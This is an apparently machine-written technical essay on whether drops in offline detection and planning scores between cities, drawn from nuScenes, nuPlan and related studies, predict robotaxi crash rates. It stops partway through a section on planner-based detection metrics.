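# Whether offline accuracy drops between cities predict robotaxi safety in a new city

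## What offline scores measure and what safety in a new city means

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Operators open these services city by city, and software that learned to drive elsewhere may be less safe in a new city. To study part of this problem, researchers train a model on driving data from one city and score it on recordings from another. The score is usually lower in the second city, and the difference is the offline drop. "Offline" means that the model is scored on recorded data, called the test set, without driving a car. When the model had no training data from the second city, researchers call this zero-shot transfer.

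Whether a robotaxi crashes also depends on software and sensors that such a score doesn't cover, on its map, and on how other drivers react. It is therefore not obvious how much one can infer about safety from the drop.

### From the sensors to the car's motion

A robotaxi typically carries cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). Detection software turns their signals into a list of the road users and objects around the car, each with a position, size, heading and speed. Forecasting software estimates where those road users will move in the next few seconds. The planner uses the list and the forecasts to choose the car's path and speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) calls this modular chain the conventional approach in industry. The alternative is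 end-to-end driving, in which one neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many recent end-to-end systems still keep structured intermediate results inside the network.

Detection errors carry over into planning. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026) observe in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* that the planner will not brake for a pedestrian the detector missed. This is true if the planner relies on that detector alone, but a deployed car may have a second sensor that picks up the same pedestrian. It also has a fallback for when it cannot continue safely, which is to slow down, stop or ask a remote worker. The operator limits the car to certain places, road types and conditions, called its operational design domain. These protections help only if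 they do not fail at the same moment as the detector. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition, such as heavy rain, makes supposedly independent parts fail together.

### What the scores count

The usual detection score is mean average precision (mAP). A typical version comes from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. Under the definition that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, give, a reported object is correct if its centre lies within a set distance of a real object of the same class. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Plotting one against the other at every confidence level gives a curve, and the area under it (leaving out the stretches where either value is below 10%) is the average precision, AP. The mAP is the mean over a set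 D of four distances, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and a set C of ten object classes:

mAP = (1 / (|C| × |D|)) × Σ AP(c, d), summed over all classes c and distances d.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 20 metres ahead and the detector places her 1.5 metres too far to the left. The detection counts as correct if the matching threshold is 2 or 4 metres. If the threshold is 0.5 or 1 metre, it counts as two errors, a false detection and a missed pedestrian. The score is the same whether or not she is about to step into the road. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) makes the standard complaint that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

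Forecasts have a simpler score, called displacement error. It is the distance in metres between the predicted path and the path the road user took, either averaged over time or measured at the end. If a model predicts that a cyclist will ride straight on and she turns, the error at four successive moments might be 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 metres, which gives an average error of 1.5 metres and a final error of 3 metres. Many models predict several possible paths, and the version of the score in *RESET* (2023) counts only the path whose endpoint is closest to the real one. This makes the score somewhat too favourable, because a planner in traffic cannot know in advance which path will turn out best. Researchers also apply displacement error to planners, using the human driver's recorded path as the right answer.

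All of these tests are open-loop, meaning that the model's output does not change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on a road, the output moves the car and so changes what it encounters. If a model steers 10 centimetres too far left every second, its error on a recording stays at 10 centimetres because each new frame starts from the human driver's position. In a moving car the errors add up, so after ten seconds the car is a metre off course, perhaps in a position absent from its training data. Tampuu and colleagues call this the distribution shift problem. In open-loop tests, a plan that is as safe as the human's can also score poorly because it is different, and a model can score well by using a shortcut. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a model gets a good displacement error on nuScenes by extrapolating the car's current motion.

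### Why scores fall between cities

A detector trained in one city has learned what vehicles, signs, road markings and buildings look like there, and a forecasting model has learned where lanes lead and how people behave at junctions. In another city, some of these things differ at once. Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right, and Caesar and colleagues chose the two partly because their vegetation, buildings, vehicles and road markings differ. Local habits, such as who yields at a junction, how close motorcycles pass and where people cross, matter most for forecasting. *HetroD* (2026), a set of drone recordings of mixed traffic, reports larger forecasting errors where traffic is denser and has more kinds of road user.

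In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a camera-based detector on Singapore alone and tested it in Boston. It scored an mAP of 10.18 out of 100, against 16.45 for the same detector trained on both cities. For a planning model, the average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.871 to 1.045 metres. The change of city may not explain the whole drop in performance, because the Singapore-only model had less than half the training data (12,435 of 28,130 samples). The detector is also not strong in either condition. Deniz and Koçyiğit report an mAP of 59.6 for a lidar-only detector on the full nuScenes validation set, which mixes both cities.

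Differences in equipment can also cause a drop. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) varied only the sensor layout on identical scenes and found that detection scores fell substantially. The Boston–Singapore comparison avoids this problem because the cars in both cities had the same sensor layout, but comparisons between datasets from different research groups often don't avoid it.

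### What counts as safety on the road

For a robotaxi fleet, safety here means crashes per million miles, counted separately by severity. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes these rates for its rider-only miles, meaning miles driven with no human driver in the vehicle. The main classes on its safety page are crashes in which anyone reports an injury, crashes in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle, and crashes that seriously injure or kill someone. A fleet's rates have to be compared with the crash rates of human drivers in the same area, because human rates differ between cities. Waymo estimates that, on the kinds of street where its cars drive, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

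Severity needs its own columns because automated fleets must report contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. In 41% of the Waymo collisions for which the company estimates the vehicles' change in speed, that change was less than 1 mile per hour. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers, gives an estimate that only 22% of 736 reported automated-vehicle crashes would have qualified for a police report.

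The rates also include crashes regardless of fault, so they are not a count of software errors. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes, and the one most clearly attributable to Waymo resulted from a mechanical failure.

Crash rates leave out some harms. Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes a crash only if something touched the Waymo vehicle, so the rate doesn't change when a robotaxi runs a red light without hitting anyone or blocks the exit of a fire station. These events also need separate counts because a car that stops whenever it is uncertain will crash less but block more roads, and a single figure would hide that tradeoff. Simulators already count them separately. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) lists closed-loop measures that include collisions, red-light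 violations, stop-sign violations and a "vehicle blocked" count for cars that take no action for more than 180 seconds.

### The difference in scale

Detection errors are far more common than crashes. Kaul and colleagues ran three research detectors on the nuScenes validation set. The detectors found between 60% and 70% of the cars, and missed between 3,252 and 3,865 cars for at least part of the time they were in view. The set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes of driving. The nuScenes cars averaged 16 kilometres per hour, so the set covers about 8 miles. That works out to roughly 400 missed cars per mile, or 400 million per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars have fewer than one.

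The figure of 400 million is rough and does not describe a robotaxi. The nuScenes team chose busy or difficult scenes and used a coarse lidar, and a car counts as missed if the detector places it 2.1 metres from its true position. Yet even a detector a thousand times better would miss 400,000 cars per million miles, so almost every error must be harmless or be corrected later.

A simple sum makes the consequence clearer. Let e be the number of errors of one kind per mile and p the chance that such an error ends in a crash. Then

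crash rate = Σ (e × p) + b,

where the sum runs over all kinds of error and b stands for crashes that no error of the car's software brings about, such as being struck from behind while waiting at a light. An offline score reflects the e's, and mostly the common ones. Imagine a car that makes 400 harmless errors per mile and one dangerous error per 100,000 miles, with a one in ten chance of a crash each time. The dangerous errors cause one crash per million miles. If a new city adds 200 harmless errors per mile, the score falls steeply and the crash rate stays put. If instead it triples the dangerous errors, the crash rate from these errors triples, and no published score has enough decimal places to register the change.

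The probability that a perception failure leads to a crash also differs between cities. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) held the probability of a perception failure fixed and varied where the failure occurred. Failures reduced safety more on the open road than at intersections in fast driving, but more at intersections in slow driving. A city with a different mix of streets can therefore have a different crash rate at the same detection score.

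### Three meanings of "predict"

People who say that offline drops predict safety may have any of three things in mind, and the evidence each needs is different.

One way accuracy drops could predict safety is by ranking cities by risk. If a model loses 10% of its score in one city and 30% in another, the robotaxi should be at greater risk of crashing in the second. Only the order has to be right, but the ranking must specify whether it uses raw crash rates or rates relative to local human drivers, since San Francisco is harder for any driver than Phoenix.

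Estimating safety requires much more than a good ranking, because it needs a rule for converting a given drop in offline accuracy into a number of crashes per million miles. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between an open-loop and a closed-loop score, with some pairs in the wrong order. But it compared eight driving methods, not cities, and neither score is a crash rate.

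An operator can use an accuracy drop as a warning without converting it into an expected number of crashes, but it needs a threshold beyond which it delays the launch until it knows the reason for the drop. This rule could delay services that would have been safe or pass ones that were not. It is also useless if every new city crosses the threshold, which is a real possibility where zero-shot drops are the norm.

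### Two opposed claims

Many engineers would expect drops in offline accuracy to overstate the danger. Offline scores weight all errors equally, whether or not they matter, and Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of detection errors fell below their thresholds for hard braking or pronounced needless slowing. (They offer the method for screening failures, not as a replacement for closed-loop tests.) The cross-city experiment also tests the model without the map, the several kinds of sensor and the distance-keeping planner that a robotaxi would have. An operator can also collect local data first instead of launching zero-shot, and *DeepUrban* (2026) confirms that training data from the same area improve forecasting results.

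The opposite claim is that scores understate the danger because the worst local situations are not in the test set. Aich and colleagues call recorded driving "nearly entirely uneventful". The nuScenes team sought out jaywalkers and construction sites, but its thousand scenes total about 5.5 hours, or some 55 miles at the average speed, while human drivers in Waymo's cities cover roughly 265,000 miles between injury crashes. The scoring rules also exclude some objects. A detector with ten classes cannot report an eleventh, and Deniz and Koçyiğit note that nuScenes leaves police vehicles out of its scored classes, so a system that correctly boxes one loses points. Objects that returned no lidar or radar signal are not scored either, although a car is most likely to hit these without detecting them. *EPSM* (2025) argues more generally that a system with high conventional scores may still make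 the misdetections that lead to severe accidents.

The two claims can both be true, because one concerns errors that the scores count and the other concerns events that they leave out. The same drop can overstate the risk from parked cars and understate the risk from an unfamiliar kind of emergency vehicle. Even though it measures the wrong errors, the drop could still work as a warning if the unfamiliar streets and vehicles that lower an ordinary score also bring the rare dangerous situations. Otherwise, an operator may delay a safe service because of a large drop, or launch a dangerous one after a small drop.

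## Tests that score a model both on recordings and in simulated driving in another city

A drop in offline accuracy matters for safety only if a model that scores worse on recordings also drives worse. The most direct check is to test one model in a new city both on recordings and in a simulator where its decisions move the car. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) did this with one planner in three new cities. The planner is dated by 2026 standards, but the test gives both scores for the same model in the same places.

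### The nuPlan location test

The test uses nuPlan, a collection of 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Engineers at the robotaxi company Motional published it with a simulator. Each city has its own difficulties: double parking in Boston, local customs about who turns left first in Pittsburgh, crowded casino drop-off zones in Las Vegas and left-hand traffic in Singapore. A planner in nuPlan receives the positions of the surrounding road users and a detailed map, and returns a path for the car.

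The open-loop score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the planner's proposed paths come to the human driver's recorded one in position and heading. A scenario scores zero if the planner misses the recorded path too often. In the closed-loop test, the formula is

scenario score = (product of the pass-or-fail marks) × (weighted average of the graded marks).

The pass-or-fail marks cover avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable surface, driving in the right direction and making progress, though half marks are possible for collisions and direction. Among the graded marks, the safety margin to other road users, measured as time to collision, and progress along the route each have a weight of 5, keeping to the speed limit has a weight of 4, and comfort has a weight of 2.

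The closed-loop test has two versions. With non-reacting traffic, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if the car is in the way. With reacting traffic, the other vehicles follow their lanes and adjust their speed to whatever is in front of them. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both versions, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model.

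The planner, UrbanDriver, is a neural network that imitates human drivers. It was trained only on Las Vegas data and then tested in all four cities. The percentages in the table are drops relative to the Las Vegas scores, calculated from the published scores.

| City | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reacting traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas (training city) | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
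| Boston | 0.57 (−37%) | 0.49 (−14%) | 0.50 (−12%) |
| Pittsburgh | 0.41 (−55%) | 0.39 (−32%) | 0.32 (−44%) |
| Singapore | 0.28 (−69%) | 0.23 (−60%) | 0.18 (−68%) |

The cities come in the same order in all three columns, and the correlation coefficient between open-loop and closed-loop scores, calculated from the four rows, is about 0.93 with either kind of traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues nevertheless call the correlation "relatively weak", based on the gap between the two kinds of score. The closed-loop score is 37% below the open-loop score in Las Vegas, but only 16% below on average in the three new cities. This shows that a high open-loop score in the training city overstates how well the model drives there, not that the two scores rank the cities differently.

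That figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four cities, and one is the training city, which should rank first on any measure. If the two kinds of score were unrelated, they would still put the three new cities in the same order one time in six.

The agreement also disappears when comparing planners instead of cities. In the main nuPlan test, which was not restricted to Las Vegas data, UrbanDriver scored 0.90 open-loop and 0.68 closed-loop with non-reacting traffic. A simple rule-based planner that follows the lane centre and keeps its distance scored 0.30 open-loop and 0.73 closed-loop. Someone choosing between them by open-loop score would have picked the one that drove worse. Open-loop scores can therefore be a poor guide to which planner to use, even if a given planner's score falls in the cities where it has more trouble.

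The open-loop and closed-loop results differ most in Boston, probably for two reasons. The open-loop score penalises any path that differs from the human's, including safe ones, so unfamiliar streets can lower it without making the driving much worse. The closed-loop score also had less room to drop. It was only 0.57 even in Las Vegas, because small errors led UrbanDriver into situations that its training data did not contain.

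In Singapore, scores on recordings and in simulated driving fall by similar amounts. Karnchanachari and colleagues attribute the city's last place to left-hand traffic. A planner that has only seen cars keep to the right will both depart from the human driver's recorded path and, in simulation, end up in oncoming lanes. Singapore is a poor guide to a US robotaxi service's expansion to another US city, because any operator would account for which side of the road people drive on but could easily overlook a local custom about left turns.

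### What the nuPlan scores leave out

The planner was given the positions of objects and did not have to detect them. Software had computed these positions after the drives, using later frames to correct earlier ones, so they were far more accurate than a car could produce while driving. The nuPlan team also left out heavy rain and night driving, which would have made the positions less accurate. The drops in the table thus come from planning and from anticipating other road users, because detection was nearly perfect and the map of each city was correct.

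Karnchanachari and colleagues tested how much live detection would matter by adding random errors to the position and size of each object, matched to the difference between live and after-the-fact detection. UrbanDriver's score with reacting traffic fell from 0.67 to 0.64, a much smaller drop than the 0.39 points that the Las Vegas planner lost in Singapore. But the errors only moved or resized objects and never removed one, so we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when the detector misses a pedestrian altogether.

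The closed-loop score also mixes danger with inconvenience. A scenario can score zero because the car hit someone or because it stood still. The scores by city do not separate the two, so the score of 0.18 in Singapore could come mostly from either.

### How zero-shot runs fail

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used nuPlan recordings from one city to train a driving policy (a model that chooses the car's next movement) to imitate human drivers, then ran it in another city without further training. They took 4,000 nine-second scenarios from each city and kept 800 of them for testing. A run counted as a success if the vehicle got close to its goal in time. For the failures, they recorded whether the vehicle had left the road, hit another vehicle, done both, or only run out of time.

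| Outcome of zero-shot runs | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, no collision | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Collided, stayed on the road | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Left the road and collided | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 63.3% |

In Singapore, the vehicle left the road in 36.0% of runs and had a collision in 3.9%. In the reverse transfer, to Boston, it left the road in 26.9% of runs and had a collision in 11.2%. The two transfers had similar overall failure rates, but collisions were nearly three times as common in Boston. A third of the Boston runs failed only because the vehicle was too slow or got stuck. The total number of failures is therefore a poor substitute for the number of collisions, even in a simulator.

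The change of city also explains less than a quarter of the Boston policy's failures in Singapore. Wang and colleagues trained a second policy in the same way on 3,200 Singapore scenarios, and it succeeded in 55.5% of the Singapore runs, against 42.3% for the Boston policy. The two policies' failure rates were therefore 44.5% and 57.7%, a difference of about 13 percentage points. Even recorded human drives reached the goal in only 88.3% of runs once they were converted into the coarse movements that the simulator allows.

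The subtraction is rough, because the two policies may fail in different runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the Singapore policy to having too little data for imitation learning. A company with millions of miles of recordings would start from a much better local result, and the change of city might then account for a larger share of the remaining failures. But without a locally trained model for comparison, readers of any zero-shot result cannot separate the effect of the city from the weakness of the model.

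A second measure in the same experiment, called realism, compares the simulated movements with those of human drivers in the target city, including their speeds, their distances from others and whether they stay on the road. Realism was 0.701 for the Singapore policy and 0.680 for the Boston policy, a drop of 3%, while the success rate fell by 24% in relative terms. A vehicle that just holds its speed scores 0.615 and reaches its goal in 19% of the runs. Driving can evidently get much worse while still resembling human driving closely, and displacement error also measures resemblance.

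The collision figures come from simulations in which the same policy drives every vehicle, with no local drivers. In one Singapore-to-Boston run, a vehicle drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end, three of the four vehicles had collided and none had reached its goal. A Boston driver might have braked or swerved in time. But two vehicles that both wrongly keep left will pass each other safely, whereas one that keeps left would be in a Boston driver's path. The collision rate for one vehicle using this policy among local drivers could therefore be higher or lower than 11.2%.

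An operator would train such a policy further before launching it in a new city. When Wang and colleagues trained the Boston policy further in a simulator built from Singapore's map, its failure rate there fell to 7.7%.

### Collision rates from recordings

Three other projects report both a collision rate and a displacement error for a transferred planning model, using the nuScenes recordings from Boston and Singapore. In *RoCA* (2025), Yasarla, Han and colleagues tested transfer between the cities in both directions for two end-to-end models that plan from camera images.

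In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive, a model of the same kind, on Boston data and scored it in three districts of Singapore. Qian and colleagues, whose Singapore-to-Boston detection scores appear in the previous section, also scored a planner called UniAD.

These collision rates come from comparing planned paths with recordings, not from closed-loop driving. The model plans a path for the next three seconds, and the scoring program checks whether that path overlaps the recorded position of another road user. The other drivers cannot react, so if the model plans to brake for a hazard, the recorded car behind keeps going and the program counts a collision, although a real driver would probably have braked too. The version of the nuPlan test in which other vehicles don't react has the same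 problem, and Karnchanachari and colleagues note that reacting vehicles reduce such false collisions.

| Zero-shot test | Displacement error | Planned paths that overlap a recorded road user |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, Boston to Holland Village (Fang and colleagues) | 1.32 m | 0.51% |
| SparseDrive, Boston to One-North (Fang and colleagues) | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| SparseDrive, Boston to Queenstown (Fang and colleagues) | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
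| SparseDrive-S, Boston to Singapore (Yasarla and colleagues) | 0.904 m | 0.174% |
| SparseDrive-S, Singapore to Boston (Yasarla and colleagues) | 1.014 m | 0.241% |
| VAD-T, Boston to Singapore (Yasarla and colleagues) | 1.245 m | 0.430% |
| VAD-T, Singapore to Boston (Yasarla and colleagues) | 1.157 m | 0.224% |
| UniAD, Singapore to Boston (Qian and colleagues) | 1.045 m | 0.442% |

Displacement errors in One-North and Queenstown differ by two centimetres, but the collision rate in One-North is four and a half times as high. In Boston, its home city, the same model had an error of 0.61 metres and a collision rate of 0.01%, and both measures were worse in every Singapore district. Displacement error therefore reflected the move to a new city, but not the difference in collision rate between One-North and Queenstown.

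Fang and colleagues also picked out the Singapore scenes in which road users interact most closely, less than 5% of the test data there. The displacement error in these scenes was 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts, but the collision rate was 1.15%, more than twice the rate in the worst district. A plausible explanation is that cars move slowly in dense traffic, so a planned path cannot end up far from the recorded one, but even a small deviation can cause a collision.

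However, these collision rates are weak evidence. When Fang and colleagues distorted the brightness of the camera images in the same close-interaction scenes, the collision rate fell from 1.15% to 0.19%. Worse images are unlikely to make a model six times safer, so the rate is probably based on only a few collisions. The district figures may have the same problem, since the number of samples per district is not published. If each district had 1,000 samples, the difference between Queenstown and One-North would be one planned collision versus four or five.

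Rows from different research groups are not comparable. Both groups tested a version of SparseDrive trained on Boston, but every district in one test has a larger displacement error than Singapore as a whole in the other. Yasarla and colleagues used the small version of the model. They also used a standardised scoring method, because earlier projects had handled details such as invalid frames in different ways.

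### One change of city, three components

Qian and colleagues scored detection, segmentation and planning on the same pair of cities. Segmentation labels each patch of a top-down view of the car's surroundings, and is scored by how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones. Compared with training on both cities, training on Singapore alone lowered detection mAP in Boston by 38% and one segmentation score by 43%, from 76.0 to 43.5. The planner's displacement error rose by only 20% and its collision rate by 18%, from 0.373% to 0.442%.

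The experiment cannot show that the planner compensated for about half of the drop in detection accuracy, because each task had its own model. The planner, UniAD, does its own detection from camera images and never received the output of the detector whose score fell by 38%. Measuring how detection errors affect planning would require connecting that detector to a planner and tracking the same objects through both.

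In the same experiment, Qian and colleagues compared seven ways of adding artificial training data to prepare the models for Boston. The planner trained with images from Panacea, an image generator, had a displacement error of 0.982 metres and a collision rate of 0.555%. The one trained with their own generator, CityGen, had almost the same displacement error, 0.984 metres, but a collision rate of 0.350%. Across these seven planners and the one trained without artificial data, the rank correlation between displacement error and collision rate, calculated from the published figures, is close to zero. Leaving out Panacea raises it to about 0.5. With only eight planners and so few collisions, the correlation is too unstable to settle whether a smaller displacement error reliably means fewer collisions, but it doesn't support that idea.

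### Ranking cities, estimating risk and giving a warning

The nuPlan test is encouraging for ranking cities by risk, but in the results of Yasarla and colleagues, which direction of transfer is harder depends on the model. VAD-T had higher displacement error and a higher collision rate when transferred from Boston to Singapore than from Singapore to Boston, while SparseDrive-S showed the reverse. An operator who wants to rank candidate cities would therefore have to test its own software, because a ranking from a published research model may not apply to it. The operator would also have to account for local human drivers, since none of these tests compares the model with the human crash rate in the target city.

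Estimating the size of the risk looks much harder. In nuPlan, each point the planner lost in open-loop score corresponded to a closed-loop loss of about 0.2 points in Boston and between 0.5 and 0.6 points in Singapore. A conversion rule fitted to one city would have been wrong by a factor of two or three in the other.

Further training in the new city also changes the relation between displacement error and collision rate. When Yasarla and colleagues gave VAD-T ordinary further training on Singapore data, its displacement error fell by only 4% but its collision rate fell by 39%, so an engineer who measured only displacement error would have missed most of the improvement. The same training cut SparseDrive-S's displacement error by 40% and its collision rate by 34%.

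The simulated collision rates are also unrealistically high. At 20 miles per hour, a nine-second run covers a twentieth of a mile. In the test by Wang and colleagues, 3.9% of Singapore runs had a collision, which at that speed would amount to nearly 800,000 collisions per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four injury crashes over that distance. Simulated contacts and injury crashes are different events, but that difference cannot explain a gap this large. These research policies are so far from a deployable robotaxi that their collision rates cannot be scaled down to estimate a robotaxi's rate.

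At first sight, the offline drop works better as a warning that a model will drive worse in a new city. The nuPlan planner's open-loop score fell in all three new cities, and it drove worse in all three. SparseDrive's displacement error and collision rate both rose in all three Singapore districts. But none of these tests includes a new city where the offline score stayed about the same, so they cannot show whether a small drop would have meant safe driving, or where an operator should set the threshold. A 30% limit on the loss of open-loop score would have stopped the nuPlan planner both in Boston, where its closed-loop score fell by 12% to 14%, and in Singapore, where it lost most of its ability to drive.

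## Detection errors and which of them could cause a crash

The nuPlan test left out detection, but a robotaxi has to detect the objects around it, and detectors also score worse in a new city. A detector can lose points by missing a pedestrian, reporting a car that isn't there, or drawing a box of the wrong size around a real car. Only some of these errors could cause a crash, and a drop in mAP doesn't show which kind has become more common.

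### What a lower detection score consists of

An early attempt to take such a drop apart came from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*. They trained a lidar detector on each of five public datasets and tested every version on all five. Four of the datasets come wholly or partly from US cities. The fifth, KITTI, comes from the area around Karlsruhe in Germany. The scores cover only cars, and a detection counted as correct if the reported box and the true box overlapped enough:

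overlap = (volume that both boxes share) / (volume that at least one of them covers) > 0.7.

They also computed a bird's-eye-view version of the score, which counts only the car's footprint on the ground. The table shows results for the five versions on Waymo's public recordings from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco.

| Training data | Footprint, 0–30 m | Full box, 0–30 m | Footprint, 30–50 m |
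|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (same dataset) | 90.4 | 87.2 | 87.5 |
| Lyft (Palo Alto) | 88.6 | 70.9 | 79.4 |
| Argoverse (Miami, Pittsburgh) | 85.7 | 44.4 | 75.9 |
| nuScenes (Boston, Singapore) | 79.8 | 43.4 | 69.4 |
| KITTI (Karlsruhe) | 48.0 | 14.0 | 50.5 |

Within 30 metres, the detector trained in Miami and Pittsburgh scored about half as high on full boxes as the one trained on Waymo's own data, but only 5% lower on footprints. It evidently located most of the cars correctly, and scored poorly on full boxes because their height was wrong or because several small errors together pushed the overlap below 0.7.

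Suppose a detector's box lies inside a pickup truck and is 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low. The footprints overlap by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which passes. The volumes overlap by 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.65, which fails, so the scoring program records one missed car and one false detection. The planner steers around footprints, so a bonnet 15 centimetres higher than detected does not affect its steering.

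Wang and colleagues concluded that car size was the main reason for the drops. They noted that the best-selling vehicle in the US was a pickup about 5 metres long, while Germany's was a compact car of about 4 metres. A detector trained in Karlsruhe is therefore biased towards small cars. Sales or registration records could supply the average car size in the target area, and correcting for it raised the full-box score for unobstructed cars within 30 metres by 41.4 points. The largest drop in that category was 73 points, from 85.3 to 11.9, so size accounts for a good part of even the worst results.

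Differences in car size probably account for much less of the accuracy drop between two US cities, where people drive similar cars. Eskandar (*An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, 2024) took a detector trained on Waymo's data and changed only the preset box size it starts its estimates from. The detector's score for cars rose from 16.4 to 66.8 on KITTI, but only from 18.7 to 21.3 on nuScenes. These gains are close to a best case because Eskandar used labelled data from the test location to choose the box sizes. Resizing cars at random during training, another common remedy, helped on KITTI but lowered the nuScenes score to 14.1.

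The low score on nuScenes after the correction may have little to do with Boston or Singapore. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams and Waymo's main lidar has 64, so distant cars return fewer points in nuScenes. The five datasets in the table were also recorded with different lidars. An operator that takes its own cars to a new city would not have this problem because it would use the same lidar.

### When a wrong-sized box matters

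When a 5-metre pickup has stopped ahead of the robotaxi and the detector draws a 4-metre box, the risk depends on where the box is placed. If the box starts at the tailgate, the missing metre is at the pickup's front end, where the robotaxi cannot hit it. If the box is centred on the pickup, the tailgate is half a metre closer than the box indicates. A robotaxi set to stop 2 metres short will stop 1.5 metres short, which is still safe. The error matters more when the robotaxi has to pass something with only half a metre of clearance.

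Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues at the self-driving company TIER IV measured how much such errors affect driving (*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, 2025). They gave a planner the true boxes from nuPlan, moved some of them by 0.6 metres, and ran the closed-loop test.

| Error in the boxes | mAP | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too near | 83.2 | 0.935 |
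| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 83.3 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too near | 77.3 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 77.3 | 0.925 |
| All boxes rotated by 7.5 degrees | 100 | 0.854 |

Errors in the position of distant objects gave the lowest mAP in the table but barely changed the driving, because the planner has time to correct them. Placing nearby objects too close to the car slightly raised the driving score, since the car kept a larger gap. Placing them too far away gave the same mAP but did real harm. A small rotation of the boxes hurt the driving just as much without lowering mAP, because this version of mAP checks only the centre of each box. If a detector misjudges the heading of a 12-metre bus by 7.5 degrees, the corners of the box are nearly 80 centimetres out of place, enough to put the bus in the wrong lane.

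Two almost equal accuracy drops could have opposite effects on safety, depending on the direction of the error. A detector trained in Germany draws boxes that are too small for US cars, while one trained in the US draws boxes that are too large for German cars. In tests by Wang and colleagues, full-box scores for unobstructed nearby cars fell by 73 points from KITTI (Germany) to Waymo (US) and by 69 points from Waymo to KITTI. If the boxes stay centred on the cars, the German-trained detector overestimates the free space around them and the US-trained one underestimates it.

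### Detection range and stopping distance

A complete miss is more serious than a badly drawn box, but how serious it is depends on speed and distance. Suppose a car reacts within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², which is firm but not an emergency stop. At speed v, in metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is

d = 0.5 × v + v² / (2 × 5).

The car needs about 26 metres at 50 km/h and about 100 metres at 105 km/h.

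Suppose the distance at which the detector reliably finds a stopped car falls from 80 metres at home to 60 metres in a new city. On a street at 50 km/h, the robotaxi would still stop with 34 metres to spare. On a freeway at 105 km/h, it could not stop in time from either distance at this rate of braking. It would hit the stopped car at about 50 km/h if it detected it at 80 metres, and at about 72 km/h if it detected it at 60 metres. Braking harder, at 8 m/s², would shorten the stopping distance to 68 metres, so the robotaxi would stop in time from 80 metres but hit the car at 40 km/h from 60 metres.

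The same loss of detection range is harmless on the street but dangerous on the freeway, unless radar or another sensor detects the stopped car earlier. On the freeway, it matters mainly for stationary or slow-moving obstacles, such as a stalled car, the end of a queue or a person on the road. When a robotaxi approaches a truck travelling 20 km/h slower, the gap shrinks by only 6 metres before the robotaxi matches the truck's speed.

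A single detection score doesn't show this difference. On Waymo's data, the three detectors trained on the other US datasets had footprint scores 2 to 11 points below the local detector's within 30 metres, the range that matters on a 50 km/h street, and 8 to 18 points below between 30 and 50 metres. The tests by Wang and colleagues stop at 70 metres, so they don't cover the 80 to 100 metres that matter on a freeway. The overall drop therefore probably overstates the danger in street driving and may not reflect the danger in freeway driving at all.

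### Scoring detections by how they change the plan

Researchers can use a planner to determine which detection errors matter, rather than deciding by hand. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a human driver would take the car. The network receives the bounding boxes of objects from the past two seconds and part of the map. It divides the ground around the car into 30-centimetre squares and estimates the probability that the car will be in each square at a given moment, up to about four seconds ahead.

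They run this planner twice on each scene. The first run uses the true boxes and gives a distribution P over the car's future positions. The second uses the detector's boxes and gives a distribution Q. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, summed over the future moments:

PKL = Σ over moments of D(P‖Q), where D(P‖Q) = Σ over squares x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

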